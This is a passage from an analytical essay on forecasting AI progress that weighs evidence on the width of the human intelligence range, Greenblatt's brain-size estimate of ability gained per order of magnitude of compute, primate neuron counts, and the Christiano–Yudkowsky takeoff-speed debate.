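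The width of the human range also depends on which people are included. Someone in a coma fails at almost any cognitive task, so the full range extends to the bottom of the scale. AI Impacts thinks people fill the whole range between complete incapacity and world-champion level, but it is more interested in where normal performance falls. For the distance to superintelligence, the relevant part of the range is between the median professional and the best one.

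### How harmful mutations could produce a wide range

Katja Grace disputes the second premise in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She argues that the smartest people could have better copies of the same brain design as everyone else, rather than a better design.

Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, so repairing it might take an afternoon. Getting from the first car that could move at walking pace to a working rocket car might take two centuries. Someone building his own car could therefore be wrong to conclude that once it matches the slowest car in the yard, a few small changes will make it as fast as the best.

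Harmful mutations could be the brain's equivalent of a broken fuel tank. Every generation introduces new ones and natural selection removes some of the old ones, so the number that people carry settles where the two balance. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each child has two new harmful mutations and that selection removes 1% of existing ones per generation. The average person would then carry 200, since 1% of 200 is two. Chance would leave some people with 170 and others with 230, and if these mutations affect the brain, people would differ in intelligence.

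How widely people differ in intelligence depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm each mutation does, not on how hard it would be to improve on the human brain. We would therefore expect people to vary in intelligence whether improving on the brain is easy or hard, so the fact that they do vary is little evidence either way.

Grace says that the strength of the inference depends on how likely it was that mutations alone would produce this much variation. If that probability is *m*, then even in a world where improvement is hard, we would see the variation with a probability of at least *m*. In a world where improvement is easy, the probability can't exceed 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing the variation can multiply the odds that improvement is easy by no more than:

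> 1 ÷ *m*

If *m* is 0.5, the odds at most double, and if it is 0.8, they rise by at most a quarter. Grace gives no figure, but she thinks the probability shouldn't be very low unless we learn more about the causes of variation.

She allows that variation would be informative in one case, if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter human. AI Impacts suggests that if people became much smarter just by spending more energy on thinking, that would also be evidence that scaling up an intelligence makes a large difference.

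This reply removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. AI developers don't start with a design as capable as Einstein that only needs repair, but they might still find that going from average to Einstein takes little extra compute. Alexander objects that even if mutations explain why people vary, the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the difference between that person and Einstein.

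He then considers whether this impression could be wrong. On an imaginary "Zoological IQ" scale, he gives mice 10 points, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. Humans are so far above other animals on this scale that a badly impaired human brain can still be far better than a chimpanzee's. The step from village idiot to Einstein is 150 points, compared with 30 from chimpanzee to village idiot. An AI that gained 4 points a year would reach chimpanzee level after five years and later spend more than 37 years within the human range.

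Alexander made these numbers up, as he did with a similar set in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). They show that a wide human range is compatible with everyone being much smarter than a chimpanzee, but they aren't evidence that the range is wide.

### What performance data can show

AI Impacts offers evidence that human performance varies widely. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Some people must work ten times as hard as others to pass their high school classes. Top researchers may also produce many times as much as ordinary ones. Physical performance varies too, even though human bodies share a design. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 meters and four times as fast over a mile.

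The Putnam result is weak evidence because the organizers choose problems that are hard for very good students. On a test like that, most people score close to zero however little they differ in ability. Physical measurements avoid this problem because they have a natural zero. The psychologist David Wechsler compared people on such measures in the 1930s and found that the best in a thousand often did only two or three times as well as the worst.

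Even a twofold difference between people could be a large distance for AI developers, depending on how performance scales with effective compute. If an AI's performance rose in proportion to effective compute, doubling performance would take 0.3 OOMs, a trivial distance. If performance rose with the tenth root of effective compute, doubling it would take a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 3 OOMs.

AI Impacts also reports that programs took decades to get from amateur to world-class play in chess and checkers, which is more direct evidence about development effort. Alexander had accepted Yudkowsky's argument before he saw Grace's evidence from games, and he tries to explain why programs took so long to cross the human range.

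Human ability in chess may span a wide range because brains evolved for other tasks and handle chess very inefficiently. Alexander compares this to a child whose powerful gaming computer runs only Minecraft, so the child has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. Bad players would then be using almost none of their brain's power, and good players much more of it. The human range could still be narrow in tasks that brains evolved to do. But Alexander doubts this explanation, because in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed to him to have stalled between the worst and best human drivers, and driving relies on vision and movement, which brains did evolve to handle.

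Another possibility is that AI is far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that its overall performance falls within the human range. Alexander finds it surprising that the average falls there so often. A commenter on his post suggested that this is because people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

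### How fast apes, children and adults learn

Adults' performance also reflects their training. A thousand years ago most people couldn't read, though their brains were much like ours. Researchers can reduce the effect of training by giving people and other primates the same unfamiliar task and counting how many attempts they need to learn it.

Figures like these circulate in online discussions of Yudkowsky's argument. The task is to pick the odd one out from a set of objects.

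| Learners | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1,470 |
| Chimpanzees | 1,310 |
| Children aged 4 to 6 | 760 |
| Best-performing humans | 138 |

The children needed 550 fewer trials than the chimpanzees, and the best humans needed 622 fewer than the children. The human range is therefore about as wide as the gap between chimpanzees and young children when measured by the difference in trials. It is much wider when measured by the ratio of learning speeds, since the children learned 1.7 times as fast as the chimpanzees and the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children. Neither comparison matches Yudkowsky's diagram, which shows a tiny human range.

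The human figures probably come from a 1968 study by Strong, Drash and Hedges. Noble and Thomas (1985) cite it as confirmation that monkeys and chimpanzees can learn a harder version of the odd-one-out problem. *Comparative studies in simple oddity learning* (Strong and Hedges, 1966) covered cats, raccoons, monkeys and chimpanzees, so it is unlikely to be the source.

The number of trials also seems to depend heavily on the procedure. Thomas and Frost (1983) report that in an earlier experiment on the harder problem, apes needed 530 to 640 trials and monkeys 940 to 2,060. Those apes learned in fewer trials than the children in the table, more likely because the experiments differed than because the apes were unusually clever. Young children are also a poor stand-in for the bottom of the adult range, because their brains are still developing. The comparison is a reason to doubt that the human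 range is tiny, but a forecaster couldn't use it to estimate a number of OOMs.

### What a narrow range would imply about superintelligence

If Yudkowsky is right that the human range is narrow, AI would need little additional progress to get from average to best human. People often infer that superintelligence would then be close too, but that depends on how the forecaster defines superintelligence. Bostrom's comparison covers both steps, since it starts at the village idiot and ends well beyond any human.

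The table uses made-up numbers to compare a narrow range with a wide one. It assumes that going from a chimpanzee's ability to Einstein's takes 10 OOMs in both cases, and that the same amount of progress takes as many OOMs above human level as below it.

| Stretch | Narrow range (OOMs) | Wide range (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Median professional to best human | 1 | 4 |
| Best human to an AI two such gaps beyond | 2 | 8 |
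| Best human to an AI as far above Einstein as Einstein is above a chimpanzee | 10 | 10 |

The middle row uses the AI Futures Project's bar, which is a multiple of the human range. If that range is narrow, then at 1 OOM a year AI would get from the best human to the bar in two years instead of eight. But reaching the bar would also mean less, because if Einstein is barely ahead of the village idiot, an AI two gaps beyond the best human is barely ahead of Einstein. Such an AI might still be very useful, since many open problems in science may be only slightly too hard for the best people, but it would be far from the right-hand end of Yudkowsky's scale.

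The bottom row sets the bar for superintelligence without reference to differences among people. With a narrow human range, AI would pass the best human three years sooner than with a wide range, but would still need ten more years to reach superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues set the bar by comparing AI with large groups of experts, and how much those experts differ from one another likewise doesn't directly affect how much compute AI would need to outperform all of them.

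A narrow human range implies a high exchange rate, but a high exchange rate need not shorten every distance. The rate can be high because an OOM of effective compute adds a lot of ability, which would bring every target closer. It can also be high because people differ so little that even a small gain in ability spans several SDs, which would bring only targets measured in SDs closer. Yudkowsky's argument supports the second explanation, because it rests on how alike people are.

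Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate argument for what lies above Einstein. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a 2006 conference, he said that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky thought that end of the scale belonged to minds such as a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet. He admits that most of his examples come from science fiction and that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy.

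Yudkowsky's 2013 paper has better arguments. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and signals travel along them at less than a millionth of the speed of light. People struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He concludes that there is a lot of room for improvement above human level, and he knows of no reason why progress should suddenly become much harder just after AI reaches that level.

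Alexander reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption, that the human range is very wide. In that case, evolution must have raised humans far above other apes in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design works. AI might then take years to cross the human range and still continue well beyond it. He notes that AI had not behaved this way at the time, since improving chess programs and self-driving cars had taken a lot of work.

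Both arguments make it more plausible that AI could far surpass the best human, but they don't show how many OOMs that would take. Yudkowsky's argument would hold whether the human range were wide or narrow.

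## Brain size and test scores among humans

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, and forecasters can use this correlation, unlike Yudkowsky's argument, to make a numerical estimate. In a footnote to his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimates from it that an OOM of training compute adds somewhere between 3 and 6 SDs of ability, several times his overall figure of 1.2. At those rates, the 10 SDs between the best human and superintelligence would take two or three OOMs instead of eight.

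### From brain volume to SDs per OOM

Greenblatt takes 1 SD of brain volume to be about 12%. Someone 1 SD above average therefore has a brain 12% larger than average, and each further SD adds another 12% on top. The number of such steps in a tenfold increase is:

> log(10) ÷ log(1.12) ≈ 20 SDs of volume

He then assumes that IQ rises by 0.3 SDs for each SD of volume. This number is just the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.3 means that people who are 1 SD above average in volume are, on average, 0.3 SDs above average in IQ, or 4.5 points. So:

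> 20 SDs of volume × 0.3 ≈ 6 SDs of IQ

Finally, he assumes that training compute is proportional to brain volume, so a brain ten times as large counts as one more OOM of compute. This gives 6 SDs per OOM.

Brain volume accounts for only 9% of the variation in IQ (a correlation of 0.3), partly because brains differ so little in size. The IQ gain per OOM is still high, because an extra 12% of volume is only a twentieth of an OOM and gives 4.5 IQ points.

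### Greenblatt's adjustments

Greenblatt considers several ways in which a brain might not scale like an AI model, and most of them lower the rate. First, developers who make a model ten times as large usually also train it on about ten times as much data, so training takes about 100 times the compute. One OOM of compute therefore increases model size by only half an OOM. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that play roughly the role of synapses (the connections between neurons). If brain volume corresponds to model size, the rate halves to 3.

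The number of synapses may also grow faster than brain volume, because each neuron in a larger brain has more neighbors to connect to. Greenblatt's evidence is that chimpanzees seem to have fewer synapses per neuron in the neocortex than humans do. If the number of synapses grows with the square of volume, a 12% larger brain has 25% more synapses. A tenfold increase in synapses then takes about 10 SDs of volume, and the rate is again 3.

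He also tries a case halfway between proportional and squared growth, with 19% more synapses per SD, and gets 5. The result should be about 4, since log(10) ÷ log(1.19) is 13 SDs of volume, and 13 × 0.3 is 4. He may have averaged the results for the two extremes, which would give 4.5.

Greenblatt's last adjustment is for the compute needed to run each system. A brain ten times as large takes ten times as much compute to run, while a model trained with ten times the compute takes only about three times as much. Part of the larger brain's 6 SD gain therefore comes from using more compute to think. Greenblatt lowers the rate from 6 SDs to 4 or 5 without showing a calculation. Counting training and running compute equally gives a figure in his range. The larger brain uses two extra OOMs, one for training and one for running, while the model uses one and a half. That is three quarters as many,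 and three quarters of 6 is 4.5.

| Assumption | Greenblatt's rate (SDs per OOM) | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute proportional to volume | 6 | 6.1 |
| Data grows along with model size | 3 | 3.0 |
| Synapses grow halfway between volume and its square | 5 | 4.0 |
| Synapses grow with the square of volume | 3 | 3.0 |
| Larger brain also costs more to run | 4 to 5 | 4.6 if both kinds of compute count equally |

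Greenblatt applies each adjustment separately to the original rate of 6, but more than one could be correct. With both the data adjustment and the halfway case for synapses, the rate is 2. With the data adjustment and squared growth, it is 1.5. Such combinations may be why the main text of his essay gives a range of 2 to 6, although no figure in the footnote is below 3.

The data adjustment is harsher than it looks because it counts extra training data as worth nothing. Having a larger brain doesn't make people live longer or read more books, so any advantage it gives them on IQ tests comes without extra data. A company that spent one more OOM of compute would get half an OOM of model size, worth 3 SDs on this evidence, and would also get three times as much data. Greenblatt himself lists the missing data as a reason why even 6 SDs per OOM might be too low.

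### How strong the correlation is

Greenblatt's correlation of 0.3 is within the published range but higher than most recent estimates. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) describes how estimates have fallen since MRI scanners made it possible to measure living people's brains. The first such study, in 1991, reported a correlation of 0.51 among 40 college students. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, then gave 0.37 in 2003, 0.29 in 2005 and 0.24 in 2015. In the 2015 analysis, published results averaged 0.30 and unpublished ones 0.17, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish strong correlations than weak ones.

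*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) is the largest meta-analysis, covering more than 26,000 people in 194 samples. Earlier teams had reached different answers from overlapping data, so Pietschnig and colleagues repeated the analysis in hundreds of defensible ways, varying which studies they included and how they combined them. Their main estimate of the correlation between brain size and test scores is 0.24. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26.

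Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, argue that the correlation is about 0.40. They reanalyzed the healthy adult samples from the 2015 meta-analysis. Many of these samples, such as groups of students, vary less in ability than the public, so they corrected for this. They also sorted the studies by test quality. The correlation was 0.39 in studies with the best tests, which were long and covered several kinds of reasoning, and roughly 0.2 in studies with only fair tests.

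Test quality affects estimates of how much ability rises with brain size. A short test measures ability with a lot of random error, which makes any real relationship look weaker, so a forecaster should prefer a figure that corrects for this. But the 0.39 correlation comes from only 565 people, and Pietschnig and colleagues object that Gignac and Bates used about a fifth of the evidence then available.

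Nave and colleagues avoided publication bias by committing to their analysis in advance. They used brain scans of 13,608 people over 40 from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and controlled for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry. Brain size had a correlation of 0.19 with scores on a two-minute reasoning test, and this didn't change when they controlled for local deprivation and place of birth instead of ancestry. People's scores varied a good deal from one sitting to the next, and correcting for this raises the correlation to as much as 0.25. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review, cites a similar correlation of 0.276 from 18,426 UK Biobank participants.

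The table shows how much the correlation matters, keeping Greenblatt's 12% for an SD of volume.

| Correlation | Compute proportional to volume (SDs per OOM) | With the data adjustment | With the data adjustment and the halfway case for synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.20 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.24 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.30 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.40 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

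The dispute among psychologists is mostly about whether the correlation between brain size and test scores is nearer 0.2 or 0.4. This difference changes the rate by a factor of two, while the assumptions about data and synapses change it by a factor of three.

The rate also depends on the 12% figure, for which Greenblatt gives no source. In the UK Biobank sample, an extra 100 cubic centimeters of brain volume was associated with a test score about 0.13 SDs higher. Combined with the correlation of 0.19, this implies that an SD of volume was about 145 cubic centimeters. If the average volume was around 1,500 cubic centimeters, an SD was a little under 10% of the average.

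A smaller spread in brain size raises the rate, because a tenfold increase then spans about 25 SDs instead of 20. With Nave and colleagues' corrected correlation of 0.25, the result is again about 6 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt's correlation may be too high and his spread too wide, but the two errors would roughly cancel, so his starting figure is still a good description of people.

### Whether larger brains cause higher scores

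To use the figure for AI, a forecaster must assume that the extra volume causes the extra ability. Greenblatt doubts that the relationship is entirely causal. Aging shrinks the brain and lowers test scores in other ways. Harmful mutations, which Grace suggested as a source of human variation, could make a brain both smaller and less effective for its size. Nave and colleagues add that the causation could run the other way, since the brain changes with use.

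Comparing siblings removes many of these problems, because siblings grow up in the same home and have the same ancestry. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, checked whether the sibling with the larger brain also tended to score higher. After correction for measurement error, the correlation within families was 0.18 for brain volume (1,022 people) and 0.19 for head circumference (2,698 people). Two earlier studies of about 35 sibling pairs each found no significant link, but samples that small would usually miss a correlation of 0.18.

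Siblings still differ in which genes they inherit. Lee and Morris (2025) explain a further test, using genetic studies, in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*. If larger brains cause higher intelligence, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should also raise intelligence, though other variants could raise intelligence without enlarging the brain. The data fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume had effects on IQ in the same direction, but only 62% of the 243 variants most clearly linked to IQ had matching effects on volume.

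Lee and Morris conclude that the link is "probably causal". But they note that the pattern weakens when larger studies add more variants, and they suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. The test also doesn't fully answer Greenblatt's worry about mutations. A mutation that disrupts brain development in general could reduce both volume and IQ without the smaller volume lowering IQ.

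If ability depends on neuron count rather than brain volume, the exchange rate could be higher or lower than the estimate based on volume. Ability would probably correlate more strongly with neuron count than with volume, which would raise the rate, but people might also differ more in neuron count than in volume, which would lower it.

Part of the correlation seems to have nothing to do with compute. Nave and colleagues separated brain volume into gray matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies and most synapses; white matter, which carries signals over longer distances; and fluid. Gray matter had the strongest link with test scores, at 0.13, which fits the view of brains as computers. But fluid, which does no computing, had a link of 0.05, almost as strong as white matter's 0.06.

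The difference between men and women is another reason for caution about Greenblatt's conversion from brain size to IQ. Men's brains are about 11% larger than women's on average, according to *Exploring sex differences*, partly because men have larger bodies. That is almost one of his SDs, so the conversion predicts that men would average about 4 IQ points more, but the sexes barely differ in average intelligence. Within each sex, people with larger brains still score slightly higher, so the comparison doesn't refute the correlation between brain size and test scores.

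Other features of the brain probably make up for the difference in size. Ritchie, Cox and colleagues (2018), in *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain*, found in scans of 5,216 people that women had a thicker cortex on average. Whatever the cause, a size difference accompanied by other structural differences can have a very different effect from the one the correlation predicts. New AI models usually differ from old ones in structure and training as well as in size.

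### From a twofold range to a tenfold increase

Even if the effect were purely causal, we would know it only for brains of ordinary size. If one SD is 12%, a person 3 SDs above average has a brain about twice as large as a person 3 SDs below, and nearly everyone falls between them. The data therefore cover about 0.3 OOMs, so a rate per OOM extrapolates to a range more than three times as wide. In Nave and colleagues' sample, the link also seemed weaker or even absent among the smallest and largest brains, though few people had brains of those sizes.

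How wrong the extension is depends on the shape of the curve, which can't be determined from the data. Greenblatt assumes that each 12% increase in brain volume adds the same amount of IQ. Nave and colleagues fitted a straight line, on which each extra cubic centimeter adds the same amount. With Greenblatt's numbers, the two assumptions predict similar gains for a brain 40% larger than average, 0.9 SDs on Greenblatt's curve and 1.0 SDs on the straight line. For a brain ten times as large as average, they predict gains of 6 SDs and more than 22 SDs.

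The figure of 22 is not credible. Greenblatt's curve is more sensible, since AI models generally need ever larger increases in compute for the same gain. But a curve that flattened out just beyond the largest human brains would also fit the data, and would put the gain from a tenfold increase well below 6 SDs.

### Why it raises Greenblatt's estimate only slightly

Greenblatt puts more weight on the gains that AI models have made, about 1 SD per OOM. He expects automated AI research to continue that trend, at least at first, and language models are much closer than brains to the systems he wants to forecast. The brain figure still "does drag up" his estimate somewhat, but the effect must be small. If he started from 1 SD per OOM and took 4.5 as the figure for brains, a weight of 6% on brains would be enough to reach his estimate of 1.2. Go-playing programs, which he thinks also suggest a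 higher rate, would account for some of the increase.

The two kinds of evidence may conflict less than they seem to. The within-family correlation of 0.18 gives 3.7 SDs per OOM before any adjustment, but 1.2 with the data adjustment and the halfway case for synapses. Without those adjustments, the correlation would have to be only 0.06 to give 1.2, and no serious estimate is that low. The adjustments rest on pessimistic assumptions, especially the one about data, but a forecaster who makes them could accept all the research on human brains and still reject a rate of 3 or more for AI.

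Another reason Greenblatt keeps brains in the estimate is that he expects returns to effective compute to move closer to those seen in brains as AI improves, at least once it is well above human level. He offers no evidence for this, but it would matter a great deal, because that is the range a forecaster needs to measure. If the rate were 3 SDs per OOM from the best human onward, the 10 SDs to superintelligence would take a little over 3 OOMs, even if AI had gained only 1 SD per OOM up to that point.

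## Brain size and cognition across primates

Human brains differ in size by a factor of two at most, so estimating the effect of a much larger increase requires comparing humans with other primates. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. If this modest difference in size explains the gap in ability, a similar increase might be enough to get from human-level intelligence to superintelligence.

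### Counting neurons

A human brain has a volume of roughly 1,200 to 1,500 cubic centimeters, three to four times that of a chimpanzee's, which is about 400. A forecaster who treats this as a ratio of computing power has to assume that larger brains have proportionally more neurons, which is false for mammals in general. The capybara, a rodent, has a 75-gram brain and the capuchin monkey a 52-gram one, but the capuchin has more neurons and far more flexible behavior.

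In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) uses neuron counts from her laboratory to explain the mismatch. Her team breaks brain tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei, labels the ones from neurons, and counts a sample. In rodents, neurons get larger as they become more numerous, so brain size grows faster than the number of neurons. In primates, neurons stay about the same size, so a brain with twice as many neurons is only about twice as large.

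*Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho, Grinberg and colleagues, 2009) reports a count of about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, close to the number expected for a primate brain of that size.

The table's whole-brain counts for apes are estimates from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, and those for monkeys come from *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. Herculano-Houzel gave the cortical counts for apes and humans when she presented *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons in primate and human evolution* (Gabi, Neves and colleagues, 2016). The elephant data come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014).

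| Species | Neurons in the whole brain (billions) | Neurons in the cerebral cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | 3.3 | – |
| Macaque | 6.4 | – |
| Chimpanzee | 28 | 6 to 7 |
| Gorilla | 33 | 9 |
| Human | 86 | 16 |
| African elephant | 257 | about 6 |

Humans have about 3.1 times as many neurons as chimpanzees in the whole brain and about 2.5 times as many in the cortex, the outer layer that handles most reasoning and planning. The distinction matters because most of a brain's neurons can lie outside the cortex. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement.

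The cortical ratio is less certain than it appears in the table. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies of the human cortex with average counts of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. If chimpanzees have 6.5 billion, the human-to-chimpanzee ratio ranges from 1.5 to 3.2.

### Brain size and performance on tests

Within primates, species with larger brains tend to perform better. Herculano-Houzel cites a 2007 meta-analysis by Deaner and colleagues, who pooled earlier research on the cognitive abilities of nonhuman primates. Absolute brain size was the best predictor of a species' ability, better than brain size relative to body size. Capuchins, for example, have much larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, but gorillas outperform them.

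*The evolution of self-control* (MacLean et al., 2014) reports new experiments on 567 animals from 36 species, including birds, rodents, elephants and many primates. In one task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for the visible food. In the other, an animal watched an experimenter move food from a familiar hiding place to a new one, and had to resist searching the old one. Absolute brain volume again predicted performance best.

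Elephants did badly on these tasks despite their huge brains. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel suggests that they may have too few neurons in the front of the cortex, though she admits that an elephant might not care about the food.

These studies support the idea that more neurons help, but they don't show how much a given increase improves cognition. Deaner and colleagues ranked species, and MacLean and colleagues reported how often each one succeeded on two tests of self-control, which cover very little of what a researcher does. Neither result can be converted into the number of human standard deviations between a chimpanzee and a person.

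### Converting a threefold difference into OOMs

The simplest conversion treats the brain as a model whose training compute is proportional to its size. A threefold difference in brain size is then about 0.5 OOMs of training compute. If training data also grows in proportion to model size, as it usually does in AI, a model three times as large needs nine times the compute, or about 1 OOM more.

The result also depends on what the forecaster counts.

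| Quantity compared | Human-to-chimpanzee ratio | OOMs if compute is proportional to size | OOMs if data grows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the cortex | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Brain volume or all neurons | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brain volume, high estimate | 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Synapses, if they grow with the square of volume | 9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The last row extends one of Greenblatt's assumptions about human brains to chimpanzees. The resulting ratio may be too high for this comparison, but his evidence on chimpanzee synapses makes a ratio somewhat above three plausible.

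The right-hand column probably overstates the growth in data. Humans take longer to grow up than chimpanzees, but not three times as long, so a child doesn't have three times as much experience to learn from. A child does get much better data, because other people talk to it and teach it, but counting years of experience doesn't measure that difference in quality.

If another step of the same size led from humans to superintelligence, AI would take six months to a year to make it at 1 OOM of effective compute a year. At Greenblatt's 6 OOMs in the first year after full automation, it would take one or two months if progress were even. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's bar for superintelligence is about 8 OOMs above the best human at Greenblatt's exchange rate.

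Brain size doesn't seem to account for most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. The most generous version of Greenblatt's conversion gives 6 SDs of IQ per OOM among people. At that rate, a human brain shrunk to a third of its size would lose about 3 SDs, for an IQ of about 55. Most people with an IQ of 55 can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do. At Greenblatt's overall rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM, even a full OOM difference in brain size would put the chimpanzee at an IQ of 82, which is far too high.

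Comparing chimpanzees with monkeys raises the same doubt. A chimpanzee has more than four times as many neurons as a macaque (0.6 OOMs), a bigger step than from chimpanzee to human. If each OOM of neurons added about the same amount of ability, the gap in ability between macaques and chimpanzees should be larger than the gap between chimpanzees and humans. But in the odd-one-out experiments described earlier, chimpanzees learned only slightly faster than monkeys. Chimpanzees may be further ahead on other tasks, but their overall lead over monkeys is much smaller than our lead over chimpanzees.

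Either the returns to brain size rise very steeply above chimpanzee size, or something other than size produced most of the human advantage. Steeply rising returns would suggest a short distance to superintelligence, whereas a cause other than size would make half an OOM the wrong number to use.

### Yudkowsky's reading of the fossil record

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky puts the size ratio at four and says we can learn very little from it, because he attributes most of the difference in cognition to better algorithms. Strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. If enlarging the brain of Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a modern human, he would expect the change to have taken much less time than it did.

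Effective compute includes better algorithms, so if Yudkowsky is right, the 0.5 to 1 OOM from brain size is only part of the distance between chimpanzees and humans. Nobody knows how to quantify the algorithmic part, but if it were worth another 3 OOMs, the whole distance would be about 4 OOMs. A second step of that size would require AI developers to increase effective compute by a factor of 10,000, rather than 3 to 10.

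His inference from the slow pace is open to question, because brain size may have been harder to change than he supposes. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, from Herculano-Houzel's group, suggests that limited energy keeps other apes from evolving more neurons and that human ancestors overcame this limit. If so, brain growth could have taken a long time even without a change in brain design, since our ancestors first needed a richer diet.

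Anatomists also disagree about how unusual the human brain is. Gabi and colleagues found that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has no larger share of neurons than expected for a primate. But *How good is the macaque monkey model of the human brain?* reports that the human neocortex is 35% larger than expected for a primate with so large a brain, and that an area at the very front is proportionally twice as large as a chimpanzee's. Part of the conflict comes from comparing neuron counts with volumes. Neither measure would settle whether the human brain uses different learning algorithms, because two networks with the same number of parts can learn in very different ways.

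Yudkowsky infers from the growth of human ancestors' brains that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor a smaller brain and the body would use the energy elsewhere, such as in its immune system. He compares this growth to the Jevons paradox in economics, in which cheaper lighting leads people to buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

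For AI, this would mean that algorithms and hardware multiply each other's value, so an order of magnitude more compute might add more ability to a better-designed system than to a worse one. But brains could also have grown because food became more plentiful or because outwitting other people became more important. Yudkowsky himself distinguishes how much thinking a larger brain adds from how much that thinking helps its owner have children, and the size of fossil skulls reflects both.

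His firmest conclusion, a modest one, is that going from Australopithecus to modern humans didn't take a hundredfold increase in brain size, even with millions of years of improving algorithms. This counts against models in which steady gains in intelligence require exponentially more hardware. He also sees no sign that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the one before, though he concedes this is hard to quantify.

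The record doesn't show what would have happened with still larger brains. The birth canal may have limited brain size before further growth stopped being useful, although Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests that some further growth was possible. Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the chimpanzee comparison, considers it "entirely pointless" to predict AI's arrival from added computing power alone, and he wouldn't use the comparison to derive a figure of half an order of magnitude.

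### Christiano's objection about selection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, challenged the comparison in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Richard Ngo quotes the argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that natural selection wasn't favoring chimpanzees that could do science, make technology or accumulate culture. A chimpanzee's success depends mostly on other things, so simple changes that would have made it much better at science could go unused for millions of years. Once selection began to favor these abilities, they could improve very fast.

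AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should find those simple changes early. A system with a chimpanzee's worth of compute, trained for research, might then be far more useful at research than a chimpanzee. If so, tripling its size to reach human level would add less than the difference between chimpanzees and humans suggests, and so would tripling it again.

Christiano also limits how much the comparison can prove, using the reasoning Grace applied to mutations. The more likely it is that his explanation is true and would produce a gap like ours even where intelligence improves smoothly, the less the gap can count as evidence for sharp jumps.

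Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees are useless for building a nuclear plant because they lack general intelligence. He added that early humans weren't selected for that task either. Selection favored chipping hand axes and outwitting neighbors, but the resulting brain could also learn nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. He concluded that a small change in design can add many skills at once.

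This is a good reply to the idea that selection for particular skills explains everything, since understanding reactors didn't help anyone's ancestors have more children. But it doesn't show that AI will make a similar jump just above human level. Yudkowsky grants that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality. He also describes the language models of the time as broad but shallow, a combination with no close parallel among animals.

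Ngo considers three reasons why chimpanzees lack advanced cultural skills, such as language and teaching, and gives rough odds that each is the most important. He puts 45% on Christiano's explanation, that evolution didn't directly select for those skills. He puts 40% on the skills being of little use without other near-human abilities, and 15% on the skills being too complex for chimpanzees to evolve. The last two explanations would be evidence for fast AI progress, because a system that lacked one ingredient could improve abruptly once it gained that ingredient.

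He also doubts that developers always find simple improvements early, since AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential critique. A commenter replied that Christiano's argument only requires developers to keep choosing systems for usefulness, even if they aren't clever, and that natural selection never selected chimpanzees for usefulness.

### An isolated human and a chimpanzee

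The Moon landing also depended heavily on factors outside any one brain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate the planet mainly because we learn from one another and build up knowledge over generations. He describes European explorers who starved where local people had lived well for thousands of years. The explorers had modern human brains, but they didn't know how to find and prepare the local food.

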